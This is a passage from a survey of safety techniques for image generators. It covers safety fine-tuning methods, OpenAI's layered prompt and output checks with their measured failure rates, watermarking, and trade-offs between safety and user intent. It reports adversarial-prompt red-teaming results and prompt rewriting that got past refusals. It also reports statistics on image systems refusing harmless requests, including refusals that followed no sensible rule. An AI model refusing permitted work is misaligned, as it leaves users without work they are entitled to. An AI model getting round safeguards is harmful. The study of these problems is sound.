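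A knife is harmless in a picture of a kitchen but not in one of an assault, and Liu and colleagues suspected that a single add-on would not learn such distinctions well for every harm. They therefore trained a separate LoRA, or expert, for each category of harm. To merge the experts into one add-on, they ran 100 unsafe prompts through all of them and copied each neuron from the expert that most often had the strongest response there. The merged add-on produced inappropriate images for 4% to 9% of prompts, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single add-on trained on all the categories.

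| Model | Flagged on their own test prompts | Flagged on I2P | FID on ordinary captions | CLIP similarity to ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% | 36% | 69.8 | 33.5 |
| with AlignGuard | 7% | 11% | 71.0 | 32.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% | 35% | 70.5 | 35.0 |
| with AlignGuard | 12% | 12% | 72.0 | 34.1 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 49% | 31% | 68.9 | 35.6 |
| with AlignGuard | 9% | 8% | 75.2 | 34.7 |

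The method can handle far more concepts than older erasure methods. When Liu and colleagues used ESD and UCE to erase all 723 concepts, the models largely lost the ability to generate images, with FIDs of 117 and 245.

AlignGuard's lead over SLD is less certain. Liu and colleagues ran SLD at medium strength, where it left 19% of I2P images inappropriate. Xiang and colleagues later tested the released SafetyDPO model against SLD at maximum strength and measured 13.7% for SafetyDPO and 12.7% for SLD. SafetyDPO's images matched ordinary captions better, with a CLIP similarity of 30.6 against 29.2. SafetyDPO also adds no work during generation once the developer merges the add-on into the model, and users cannot switch it off as easily as SLD.

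### A reward that changes with the prompt

In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) used GRPO instead of fixed pairs. An ordinary prompt-matching reward would encourage the model to draw nudity whenever a prompt described it, so they changed the text that the reward compares the image with.

HPSv2 turns texts and images into vectors of length 1. Kumar and colleagues averaged the vectors of some safe descriptions, subtracted the average for unsafe ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a safety direction v. If the prompt's vector z points away from v, meaning that z · v is negative, the reward uses a shifted target:

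z' = ( z + α·v ) / ‖ z + α·v ‖

The reward is the image's vector multiplied by z', or by the original z if the prompt counts as safe. The value of α is set to 0.5.

Suppose a prompt for a nude has the vector (−0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate measures safety. The shifted target is about (−0.12, 0.99). The shift lowers the reward for an explicit image at (−0.6, 0.8) from 1.00 to 0.87 and raises the reward for a clothed version at (0, 1) from 0.80 to 0.99. The clothed image now gets the higher reward, and the rest of the prompt still affects the score.

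The team trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 nudity prompts and 7,100 prompts similar to GenEval's. They also trained a variant whose safety direction used only unsafe descriptions.

| Model | Exposed body parts detected on I2P | Images flagged on I2P | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 646 | 48.9% | 37.4 |
| SafeDiffusion-R1 | 31 | 18.1% | 52.3 |
| Variant with unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 33.4% | 48.5 |

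The paper's summary cites 15 detections and a rate of 18.1% together, but these results come from different models. The main version's lower rate is still notable because its unsafe training prompts covered only nudity, a small part of what I2P tests.

The effect on ordinary prompts is mixed. The GenEval score rose from 42.1% to 47.8%, but the training prompts resembled the test prompts. Training on nudity prompts alone raised it to 44.1%. CLIP similarity to ordinary captions barely changed, but FID became clearly worse. Kumar and colleagues attribute the worse FID to training on the model's own images, which look different from the photographs used for comparison. They may be right, but they did not have people rate the images to check.

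The choice of descriptions matters a great deal. Building the safety direction from a wider range of descriptions caused the GenEval score to collapse to 10.8%. Penalising similarity to unsafe prompts also removed nearly all nudity, but in a separate test it raised FID from 91 to 167, compared with 99 for the shifted target.

### Changing only the problem area

Some unsafe images need only a small correction. The prompt "A statue of a mermaid" is harmless, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 may generate a nude torso. In *Focus-N-Fix*, Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained the model to repair the torso and leave the rest of the picture alone.

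Their method extends DRaFT, which trains on the reward's gradient. For each prompt, the original model and the model in training start from the same noise and produce images I_0 and I. A classifier for explicit content supplies the reward r, which is higher for less explicit images. The same classifier also shows which pixels of I_0 influenced its verdict most, and these form a mask M, equal to 1 in the problem area and 0 elsewhere. Training maximises

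E[ r(I, c) − β · ‖ (1 − M) ⊙ (I_0 − I) ‖ ]

where ⊙ multiplies the two grids pixel by pixel. Changes inside the mask cost nothing, while changes outside it reduce the objective. The finished model needs neither the mask nor the classifier.

Xing and colleagues trained on 50,000 neutral prompts and tested 100 others for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had produced over-sexualised images. Eleven people compared each new image with the original:

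| Method | Safer | Less safe | Worse match to the prompt, more visual flaws, or both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 63% | 8% | 41% |
| DRaFT, without the mask | 59% | 11% | 52% |
| Focus-N-Fix | 69% | 1% | 26% |

The mask halved the side effects of DRaFT, though about a quarter of the images still got worse in some other way. The approach suits harms that occupy part of an image. It is less useful when the whole scene breaks a rule, because the mask would then cover most of the image. Its safety tests used neutral prompts, so they do not show how it would handle deliberate requests for explicit content.

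### What the user gets instead

When given a prohibited request, these methods generally produce a substitute image instead of refusing. AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 train the model to draw a safer version of the scene, while SLD and the policy from Han and Lee alter the image during generation. CASG may change the content more when the harm is part of the main subject, which Xiang and colleagues consider acceptable for malicious requests.

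Liu and colleagues also tried training Stable Diffusion 1.5 to respond to unsafe prompts with a black image or a picture bearing a warning sign:

| Preferred image for an unsafe prompt | Inappropriate images | FID on ordinary captions | CLIP similarity to ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 21% | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Warning sign | 16% | 70.0 | 33.1 |
| Similar safe scene | 7% | 71.0 | 32.3 |

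The safe scene gave the best protection, perhaps because it differs from the unsafe image mainly in the harmful part, making it clear what the model should change. The warning sign did slightly less damage to ordinary images. Liu and colleagues made the warning image by placing a sign over an unsafe picture, so a cleaner design might have worked better.

A warning sign would also tell the user that a rule had affected the result. The other methods give no such notice. A medical illustrator who asks for a deep wound and gets unbroken skin cannot tell whether the model misunderstood the prompt or avoided the subject, and may waste time rewording the request.

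A service that uses SLD, CASG or Han and Lee's policy could add a notice fairly easily, because the sampler calculates how strongly it intervenes. CASG also identifies the category of harm. AlignGuard, SafeDiffusion-R1 and Focus-N-Fix change the model's weights and produce no such signal, so a service that uses them would need a separate check on the prompt. Schramowski and colleagues urge everyone who uses SLD to state what content it suppresses, but a general statement would not tell the illustrator whether the method had altered a particular image.

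## Checks on prompts and outputs in deployed systems

Companies that host an image generator can add separate checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image. These checks can work with any kind of generator, and a company can update them without retraining the image model. OpenAI has published figures on the checks around ChatGPT Images, although it has not said whether the generator uses diffusion.

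### One request, step by step

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks ChatGPT to show her in a bikini. In its system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, from September 2026, OpenAI describes four stages at which it can intervene:

1. **Refusal before generation.** A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before it reaches the image generator.
2. **Input check.** A separate model, trained to reason about images, intent and policy, examines all the text and pictures that go into the generator.
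3. **Output check.** The same model examines the finished image before the user sees it.
4. **Later review.** Automated systems and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI sometimes suspends accounts.

Refusing a request before generating an image saves computation, and the decision can take into account any purpose the user has stated. But the system has to decide without an image to check. For example, the words "show her in a bikini" don't indicate whether "she" is a real person.

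The input check can evaluate the words together with the photograph, which suggests that the woman is real. Harmful edits often depend on this combination, as the Grok case showed. The check still can't detect whether the colleague has agreed.

Only the output check can catch content that nobody requested. If a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for "a day at the pool", and the generator draws the colleague half undressed, neither the text nor the photograph gives much warning. In other cases the prompt is more revealing than the image. A picture of people carrying boxes out of a polling station may look harmless even if the user asked for it as proof of fraud.

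Later review can connect requests that look innocent one at a time, such as a series of laboratory diagrams that together amount to instructions. It can't stop the first images, but it can stop the same person from continuing. OpenAI describes this stage in detail only for biological misuse. It had taken this risk seriously since Images 2.0, when a bioweapons expert judged that a few of the generator's infographics might help a novice make dangerous substances.

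A system with separate checks can also show users why an image was blocked. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer complains that the system blocked a picture of two women in leotards leading an aerobics class. The error message included the stage (output) and the category (sexual). According to the developer, ChatGPT accepted the same request, so products that use the same image model may apply different checks.

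### Uploaded pictures of children

OpenAI checks uploads against the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. It uses a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to find new abuse images, as described in OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*.

Ordinary photographs of children need a different check, because the danger lies in what someone might do with them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts uploaded images into realistic children, realistic adults and everything else. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the 1,113 realistic children and missed about 33, while 20% of the images it labelled as realistic children were something else. OpenAI had deliberately tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. At launch, the company did not allow any edits to realistic pictures of children, so mistaking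 a young-looking adult for a child could stop that adult from editing their own photograph, and missing a child could let someone edit the child's picture.

Outsiders have had little information about how well classifiers detect new abuse images. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* counts fewer than five such commercial products and argues that their makers have little incentive to publish rigorous results. In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its classifier, with sections on accuracy, performance across demographic groups and known limitations.

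### What each check catches alone

The clearest figures on separate checks come from OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0. OpenAI generated images from prompts written to elicit prohibited content, and an AI grader used the consensus of ten judgements to decide which images broke the rules. OpenAI then tested which of those images its prompt check and its image check would each have caught.

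| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by both checks | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the image check | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

In standard mode, the image check alone would have caught 87.3% of the prohibited images, and the prompt check alone 77.2%. Together they caught 96.1%. If their mistakes were independent, about 20 images would have passed both checks. The actual number was 27, so the two checks share few mistakes beyond those expected by chance.

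Thinking mode, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, produced far fewer prohibited images than standard mode. But the checks caught only 87.5% of them, compared with 96.1% in standard mode, probably because thinking mode had already dealt with the obvious cases. As a result, prohibited images that got past the checks made up 0.84% of all images, almost the same share as in standard mode. Had the checks still caught 96.1%, that share would have been only about 0.26%. Developers therefore can't estimate the benefit of an extra safeguard by multiplying success rates that they measured separately.

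All these figures depend on the grader. If the grader misses the same kinds of unsafe images as the checks do, the test counts those images as safe and makes the checks look better than they are.

### The test of Images 2.5

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested the whole system with two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and compared them with Images 2.0. Each prompt had one of three outcomes: a safe image, a block, or a prohibited image that the user would have seen. The table gives all three outcomes for Sunburst and only the prohibited images for the other models.

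| Category | Sunburst: safe image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: prohibited image | Flare: prohibited image | Images 2.0: prohibited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
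| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

The system blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, while most political prompts led to a safe image. The block rate doesn't show how often the Sunburst model on its own would have drawn a prohibited image, because a request refused before generation leaves no image to judge, and some of the blocked prompts might have produced harmless ones.

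The new models also look safer than Images 2.0 overall, but none of the differences in prohibited images was statistically significant. OpenAI published percentages without the number of prompts. For sexual content, the percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, with one prohibited image from Sunburst, two from Flare and four from Images 2.0. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two systems' outcomes differed. With these counts, the strongest evidence for Sunburst would be three prompts that failed only on Images 2.0 and none that failed only on Sunburst. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven a quarter of the time.

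The 0% failure rate for extremism is uncertain because the percentages in that row are consistent with a sample of just 39 prompts. With so few, the true failure rate on similar prompts could still be about 7%.

Rates from different system cards are hard to compare. In the April test, 0.87% of images from Images 2.0 in standard mode were prohibited and got past both checks. The September card gives 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the prompts, grading or safeguards may have changed in between. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and has a separate card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so the figures for Images 2.5 describe an older version.

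### What these figures leave open

The failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower than on these adversarial prompts, but people create 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If one in a million of those images were prohibited and got through, that would be 4,000 a week.

OpenAI also states that its results apply to a fixed set of prompts, so they don't show how the system handles new attacks. Outside testers still found failures in October 2026. gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reports that safeguards on recent OpenAI and Google models did not reliably prevent nudes. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* reports that OpenAI's new generator made images with false claims about US election candidates in 80%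 of cases.

The 80% is compatible with the 0.35% in the political row of OpenAI's table because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI counted images that broke its own policy, while NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counted images that conveyed a false claim. A system can rarely break its provider's policy and still produce many misleading images if the policy permits them or the grader doesn't recognise the claim as false.

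In October, OpenAI also announced that its system would turn images of election interference into cartoons, rather than block them or draw them as requested, so that viewers are less likely to mistake them for evidence. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, sees this as an attempt to protect free speech without appearing reckless. Using cartoons could work well for satire, which seldom needs to look like a photograph. However, the system must first recognise the subject, and a cartoon can still spread a false claim.

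The table also has no separate row for edits of real photographs. OpenAI groups image-based requests under "Other", with religious satire, attempts to bypass the safeguards and compromising pictures of real people. The table therefore doesn't show how often the system would have failed on the bikini request.

Finally, the test used only prompts meant to produce prohibited images, so a system that refused every request would score a perfect 0%. OpenAI measured wrongful refusals for its GPT-4o generator in 2025, using thousands of conversations from people who had tried to break its safeguards. Letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the other checks, reduced prohibited outputs from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9% to 14.4%. The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't include a wrongful refusal rate, so they can't show whether the newer systems strike a better balance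 between the two errors.

### Checks for other image models

Someone who builds an app around an open-weight diffusion model has to choose and run the checks. The filter released with Stable Diffusion was an image classifier based on CLIP. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* states that it can identify images that are "not safe for work", but the entries for its developer and licence read "More information needed". The card therefore gives an app's owner little basis to judge whether the filter is good enough.

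OpenAI offers developers a free classifier that accepts text and images. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists 13 categories, but only the six that concern sexual content, violence and self-harm cover images. The categories for hate, harassment, illegal activity and sexual content involving minors apply only to text. If an innocent-sounding prompt led to a racist caricature, the prompt check would probably pass the prompt, and the image check would have no category for the picture.

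The published accuracy figures cover only text. They use the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.950 for sexual text but only 0.637 for threatening harassment.

### Marks that show where an image came from

Telling people that AI made an image can help when the image looks harmless but misleads them. OpenAI marks pictures from Images 2.5 with C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. C2PA metadata is a signed record of where the picture came from, attached to the image file. It can carry detailed information, but a screenshot doesn't keep it. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the image itself, which software can detect even if the metadata is gone. Images 2.0 used a watermark together with OpenAI's internal detection tools. Using the same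 technology across several companies could make it easier to check images from different generators.

These marks are most useful for pictures that can be mistaken for records of real events or publications. For example, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reports that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers. If a social network detected the mark and labeled the picture, readers would know that the front page was not a scan of the newspaper.

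The mark helps only if someone reads it. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most of the chatbots tested could not identify AI-generated media, even media they had created themselves. People who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real may therefore get a wrong answer even if the picture carries a mark.

A missing mark is also weak evidence that a picture is real, because some generators add no marks and users of open-weight models can remove the code that adds them. Suppose half of suspicious pictures are AI-generated, 30% of those carry a mark that a detector can read, and real photographs never carry one. If the detector finds no mark, the chance that a picture is AI-generated falls only from 50% to 41%.

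A mark would do very little for the colleague in the bikini picture, because the image can humiliate her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Surviving metadata might show which tool made the picture, but only the earlier checks could have prevented it.

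## Where safety and user intent conflict

A safety method can make a model worse at permitted requests even if the model refuses none of them. Someone who asks for three red cups may get two, with no sign that training against nudity caused the mistake. Other conflicts are easier to notice, such as when the model refuses a harmless prompt or shows different people from the ones the user described.

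### Damage that the usual scores miss

In July 2026, Yousaf and colleagues compared published safety methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of them, DES, retrains the text encoder to move the embeddings of unsafe prompts towards a safe target while leaving those of harmless prompts where they were. FID and CLIPScore showed almost no loss in performance from DES, but TIFA, which uses separate questions to check objects, colours and counts, showed a clear loss.

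| Model | Attack success rate | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.6% | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 |
| SLD (medium) | 59.8% | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 |
| STEREO | 2.5% | 21.7 | 24.6 | 69.9 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 |

The attack success rate is an average over five sets of prompts that tend to produce nudity. SAGE is the team's own method.

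The damage was uneven. With DES, the TIFA score for food fell from 84.1 to 71.1, while the score for spatial relations hardly changed. CLIPScore was about the same for every category, so it did not reveal the problem with food. AdvUnlearn's counting score fell from 63.6 to 44.5. Scores also fell on 100 long prompts from DPG-Bench, from 56.1 for the original model to 44.5 for DES and 34.0 for AdvUnlearn.

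### Crowded embeddings

Yousaf and colleagues think that the text encoder is to blame. They measured how widely it spreads the embeddings of harmless prompts:

S = (1/B) · Σ ‖ z_i − z̄ ‖²

Here z_i is the embedding of prompt i, scaled to length 1, and z̄ is the average over all B prompts. DES reduced S to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to about 72%. The team also listed each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after safety training, and calculated the overlap by dividing the number of prompts on both lists by the number on at least one. If three of five neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

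Both changes could plausibly cause mistakes. If the representation of "three red cups" moves very close to that of "two red cups", the image network receives nearly the same input for both and has less information to determine how many cups to draw.

Among the prompt categories tested with DES, those whose embeddings crowded together most also lost the most on TIFA. The loss had a correlation of −0.86 with the remaining spread and −0.90 with neighbour overlap. These correlations are strong, but they cover about a dozen categories and a single safety method, and they don't prove that crowding caused the errors. DES may have disturbed food prompts more than others, which could have both crowded their embeddings and destroyed other information that the image network needed. Crowding also can't explain every loss in the table, because MACE doesn't change the text encoder and still lost 13.7 points.

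SAGE tests the explanation more directly by adding two terms to DES's training loss. The first, max(0, S_0 − S_θ), penalises the encoder only when the embeddings' current spread, S_θ, falls below their original spread, S_0. The second preserves the pattern of similarities between each harmless prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours.

Preserving the old pattern is risky because some harmless prompts were already close to "nudity" in the original encoder. SAGE therefore shifts each embedding towards "nudity" before applying the second term. In a smaller test, leaving out this shift raised the attack success rate from 1.1% to 4.3%.

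| Terms added to DES | Attack success rate | TIFA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 71.6 |
| Spread | 1.1% | 74.5 |
| Neighbours | 1.7% | 76.0 |
| Both (SAGE) | 1.2% | 75.4 |

This is better evidence than the correlations, because the team changed the arrangement of the embeddings and TIFA rose. Still, any term that keeps the encoder closer to its original state might have raised TIFA. A useful control would increase the weight of DES's existing term for harmless prompts.

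SAGE's reported attack success rate may also be slightly too low, because the team used prompts from the final test sets to help choose the number of neighbours. The rate varied with that number without a clear pattern: 1.1% with 15 neighbours, 3.3% with 20 and 1.4% with 50.

SAGE did less well on Stable Diffusion 2.1 than on version 1.4. Attacks still succeeded 12.2% of the time, and TIFA fell from 79.1 to 75.7. On the same model, AlignGuard had almost the same TIFA score, 75.9, but an attack success rate of 36.5%. Both versions of Stable Diffusion date from 2022, and it is an open question whether SAGE would work on newer models such as FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3, which use a T5 encoder as well as CLIP's.

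### Refusals of harmless requests

Measuring over-refusal requires prompts that look dangerous but aren't. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,600 of them in nine categories. One prompt asks for a tutorial on destroying infrastructure with fireworks in Minecraft. A language model wrote the prompts, many based on an older test for chatbots, and then removed those it classified as harmful. People checked samples of the remaining prompts and found more than 92% in each category harmless. The team also wrote 1,785 harmful counterparts.

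The table gives results for 1,800 of the harmless prompts and for the harmful ones, with fewer prompts for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT. A system handled a harmful prompt safely if it refused or its image contained nothing harmful.

| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with an image filter | 2.0% | 19.5% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 18.5% | 67.4% |
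| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |

Safer systems generally refused more harmless prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the developers' version of DALL-E 3 was both safer and less likely to refuse harmless prompts than Imagen 3 and FLUX1.1 Pro, so those two could have improved on either measure without getting worse on the other.

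Some refusals followed no sensible rule. DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro each refused more of the harmless prompts about illegal activities than the harmful ones. A prompt for a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes was refused, while a prompt for a realistic version of the same scene was accepted. Both prompts contain the word "smuggling", so that word can't explain the difference.

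These rates are much higher than ordinary users would have met, because Cheng and colleagues kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, often refused. The choice of prompts also made a large difference in OpenAI's 2025 tests of GPT-4o's autoregressive image generator. Letting the chat model refuse requests raised the rate of wrongful refusals from 10.1% to 17.0% on synthetic conversations designed to probe the rules, but only from 0.4% to 0.7% on text prompts modelled on real use. On the realistic prompts, it also reduced unsafe results only slightly, from 7.1% to 6.8%.

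The evidence for newer systems is indirect. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with short descriptions of everyday scenes, such as a person sprinting on a track. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of these requests, mostly ones from the race, religion and profession categories, while OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no image for only 0.3%. Neither is known to be a diffusion model. Some of the missing images may have been technical failures, but the large difference between categories suggests that safeguards caused many of them.

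Nano Banana 2 seems much less cautious about images that look ordinary but can do harm when someone uses them. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested eleven generators with requests for such images, and Nano Banana 2 refused only 3.0% of the time. The two benchmarks use different prompts and settings, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but they are consistent with a system that reacts more to sensitive subjects than to likely harm.

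GPT Image 2 refused most often in *FVH-Bench*, at 5.4%, but it also followed the prompts best. As a result, 94.6% of its assessed images scored above 4 for harm. For Google's older Nano Banana, which followed the prompts less closely, the figure was 24.8%.

Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting harmless prompts so that systems would accept them. For prompts about illegal activities, this cut the refusal rate of DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%. But only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. The others would have given the user a picture of something else, which still counts as a success if only refusals are measured.

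### People the prompt doesn't describe

The prompt "a mover helping with relocation" doesn't specify the mover's sex, so the model has to fill it in. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each scene: a neutral one, one specifying the stereotype ("a man mover") and one specifying the opposite ("a woman mover"). With the neutral prompts, Qwen-Image drew the stereotype in 52% of images and the opposite in 5%, according to one automated judge. The figures were 37% and 3.5% according to a second.

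The 1,831 scenes are not typical, because the team picked them from 4,705 candidates for showing a stereotype when Qwen-Image generated them. Only about a third of all the candidates leaned towards the stereotype.

More worryingly, models can draw the stereotype even when users ask for the opposite. Where all three images from a neutral prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. It drew the stereotype in 31% of the images where the user had asked for the opposite. When the request was for a woman mover, every image the team sampled showed a man. On Stable Diffusion 3, the gap between the two kinds of request reached 59 percentage points. A model that reliably drew the woman mover would serve both safety and user intent, so the two do not conflict here.

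Safety and user intent can conflict when a prompt doesn't specify what a person should look like. A user who asks for "a doctor" may have no preference or may be picturing someone in particular, while developers often aim for a range of people across many images. In OpenAI's tests of prompts for single people, DALL-E 3 drew men 86% of the time and people classified as white 90% of the time. For GPT-4o's image generator, the figures were 79% and 67%.

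Pushing for variety can go wrong when the context already determines who should appear, so OpenAI also tested prompts such as "the founding fathers". The people in the images matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% with GPT-4o.

Google had made this mistake in public a year earlier. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a senior vice president explained why the company had paused Gemini's pictures of people about three weeks after launch. The feature used Imagen 2, a diffusion model. Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes Raghavan gave. Google had tried to show many kinds of people but made no exception for requests where a mix was clearly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. 9to5Google's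 *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* quotes Google's examples of specific requests, "a Black teacher in a classroom" and "a white veterinarian with a dog".

A correction that suits "a doctor" was thus also applied to prompts that already specified who should appear. To avoid this, a system has to identify which features of the people a prompt leaves unspecified, which is hard to automate. Dai and colleagues had a language model rewrite neutral prompts to make Qwen-Image's pictures less stereotypical, and gave credit only if the picture still showed the requested scene. The original model scored 27.4 out of 100. Rewriting scored 26.6 without further information, 30.3 when the system had to look up a likely stereotype in a database, and 36.0 when it was given the relevant stereotype. Even the largest gain is uncertain, because a different judge found no significant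 improvement on the part of the data it scored.

### Why a weighted sum can fail

Training needs a single reward, so a developer who wants both intent and safety often adds them up:

r = (1 − w) · intent + w · safety

where w is the weight on safety. Suppose a model can produce these three images for a prompt:

| Image | Intent | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.74 | 0.52 |

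Image A gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.7w and image B gets 0.6 + 0.3w. When w is below 0.3, A wins because its high fidelity to the prompt outweighs its safety score of only 0.2. A developer who cares mostly about intent and sets w to 0.25 would therefore train the model to make images like A, which may break the rules.

Image C never gets the highest score at any weight. It comes closest at w = 0.3, where it scores 0.674 and A and B both score 0.69. Changing the weight therefore only switches the choice between A and B, even though C may be exactly what the developer wants if a safety score of 0.5 is good enough.

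A hard constraint avoids both problems. The developer sets a minimum safety score and picks the image with the highest intent score among those that meet it. With a minimum of 0.5 the choice is C, and with a minimum of 0.8 it is B. If no image meets the minimum, the system refuses. The output checks in deployed systems work roughly like this, blocking any image they flag as unsafe, however well it fits the prompt.

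During training, it is harder to impose a limit on every image. A common approach limits the average instead:

maximise E[ intent ] subject to E[ harm ] ≤ δ

The program adds a penalty λ · (E[harm] − δ) and automatically raises the weight λ for as long as the model exceeds the limit δ. Because the limit applies to average harm, a model that draws a prohibited image once in a hundred attempts still satisfies the constraint when δ is 1%. The limit also depends on the scorer's accuracy near the threshold, since training pushes the model toward images that only just pass.

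SAGE's spread term behaves like a limit, penalizing the encoder only when its embeddings become less spread out than before. In a small experiment, Yousaf and colleagues compared it with a penalty on both increases and decreases in spread. The one-sided version had an attack success rate of 1.1% and a CLIPScore of 26.4, against 2.4% and 25.9 for the two-sided version. Letting the embeddings spread out further apparently gave safety training more flexibility. The limit protected ordinary prompts rather than safety, so the experiment does not show how well a hard limit on prohibited images would work.

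Another approach is to find the best available trade-offs, called the Pareto front, before choosing between them. An option is on the Pareto front if no other option is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the first table of this section, SAGE has a lower attack success rate and a higher TIFA score than SLD, MACE and STEREO. A developer who cared only about these measures would therefore rule out those three and choose between the original model, SAGE, DES and AdvUnlearn.

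DES is a real counterpart of image C. If safety is 100 minus the attack success rate and TIFA measures intent, the original model has the highest weighted sum only when the safety weight w is below about 0.013. SAGE has the highest sum from there until w reaches about 0.94, and AdvUnlearn has it above that, so DES is never the best choice by this measure. A developer with a hard limit of 1% on attack success would choose DES, which scores 8.5 TIFA points higher than AdvUnlearn. But the attack success rates of SAGE and DES differ by only 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to matter in practice, and a sensible developer would question the limit before giving up 3.8 TIFA points to meet it.

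### Letting users set their own limits

Every method so far applies one safety standard to everyone. A medical teacher may need accurate anatomical images that a parent would not want a child to see. In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to apply different limits to different people.

In one study, researchers invented 1,000 users by sampling attributes such as age, religion and health. GPT-4.1-mini then inferred which of seven kinds of content, including violence, sexuality and hate, each user would accept. For each prompt, the researchers marked the safe image as preferred if the user rejected the subject and the unsafe image if the user accepted it. Users had no control over illegal content, intellectual property infringement or political content.

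Training uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, with a user embedding u as an extra input. In each cross-attention layer, a small added network, the adapter, processes u, and the layer adds the result to what it gets from the prompt. Training changes only the adapter, which makes generation about 6% slower and needs 16 kilobytes of storage per user.

The table shows results on Stable Diffusion XL for three of the team's five test profiles. The first column uses unsafe prompts from the team's own dataset, and the other two use ordinary captions.

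| Model | Images flagged as inappropriate | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.0% | 5.90 | 36.0 |
| AlignGuard | 46.5% | 5.37 | 36.1 |
| Most permissive profile | 39.0% | 6.05 | 36.4 |
| Middle profile | 29.1% | 5.81 | 35.9 |
| Strictest profile | 9.6% | 5.51 | 34.3 |

Stricter profiles produced fewer flagged images, but the pictures were plainer and matched the prompt somewhat less well. The permissive profile scored higher on aesthetics than the original model, more likely because it was trained on new images than because it relaxed overcautious limits. Lei and colleagues give the second explanation, but the original model had no such limits to relax.

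The team also measured how often images stayed within a particular user's limits. Their method's images did so 68.4% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the best alternative, AlignGuard with a language model that rewrote the prompt for each user. For users not in the training data, the rates were 65.2% and 54.4%.

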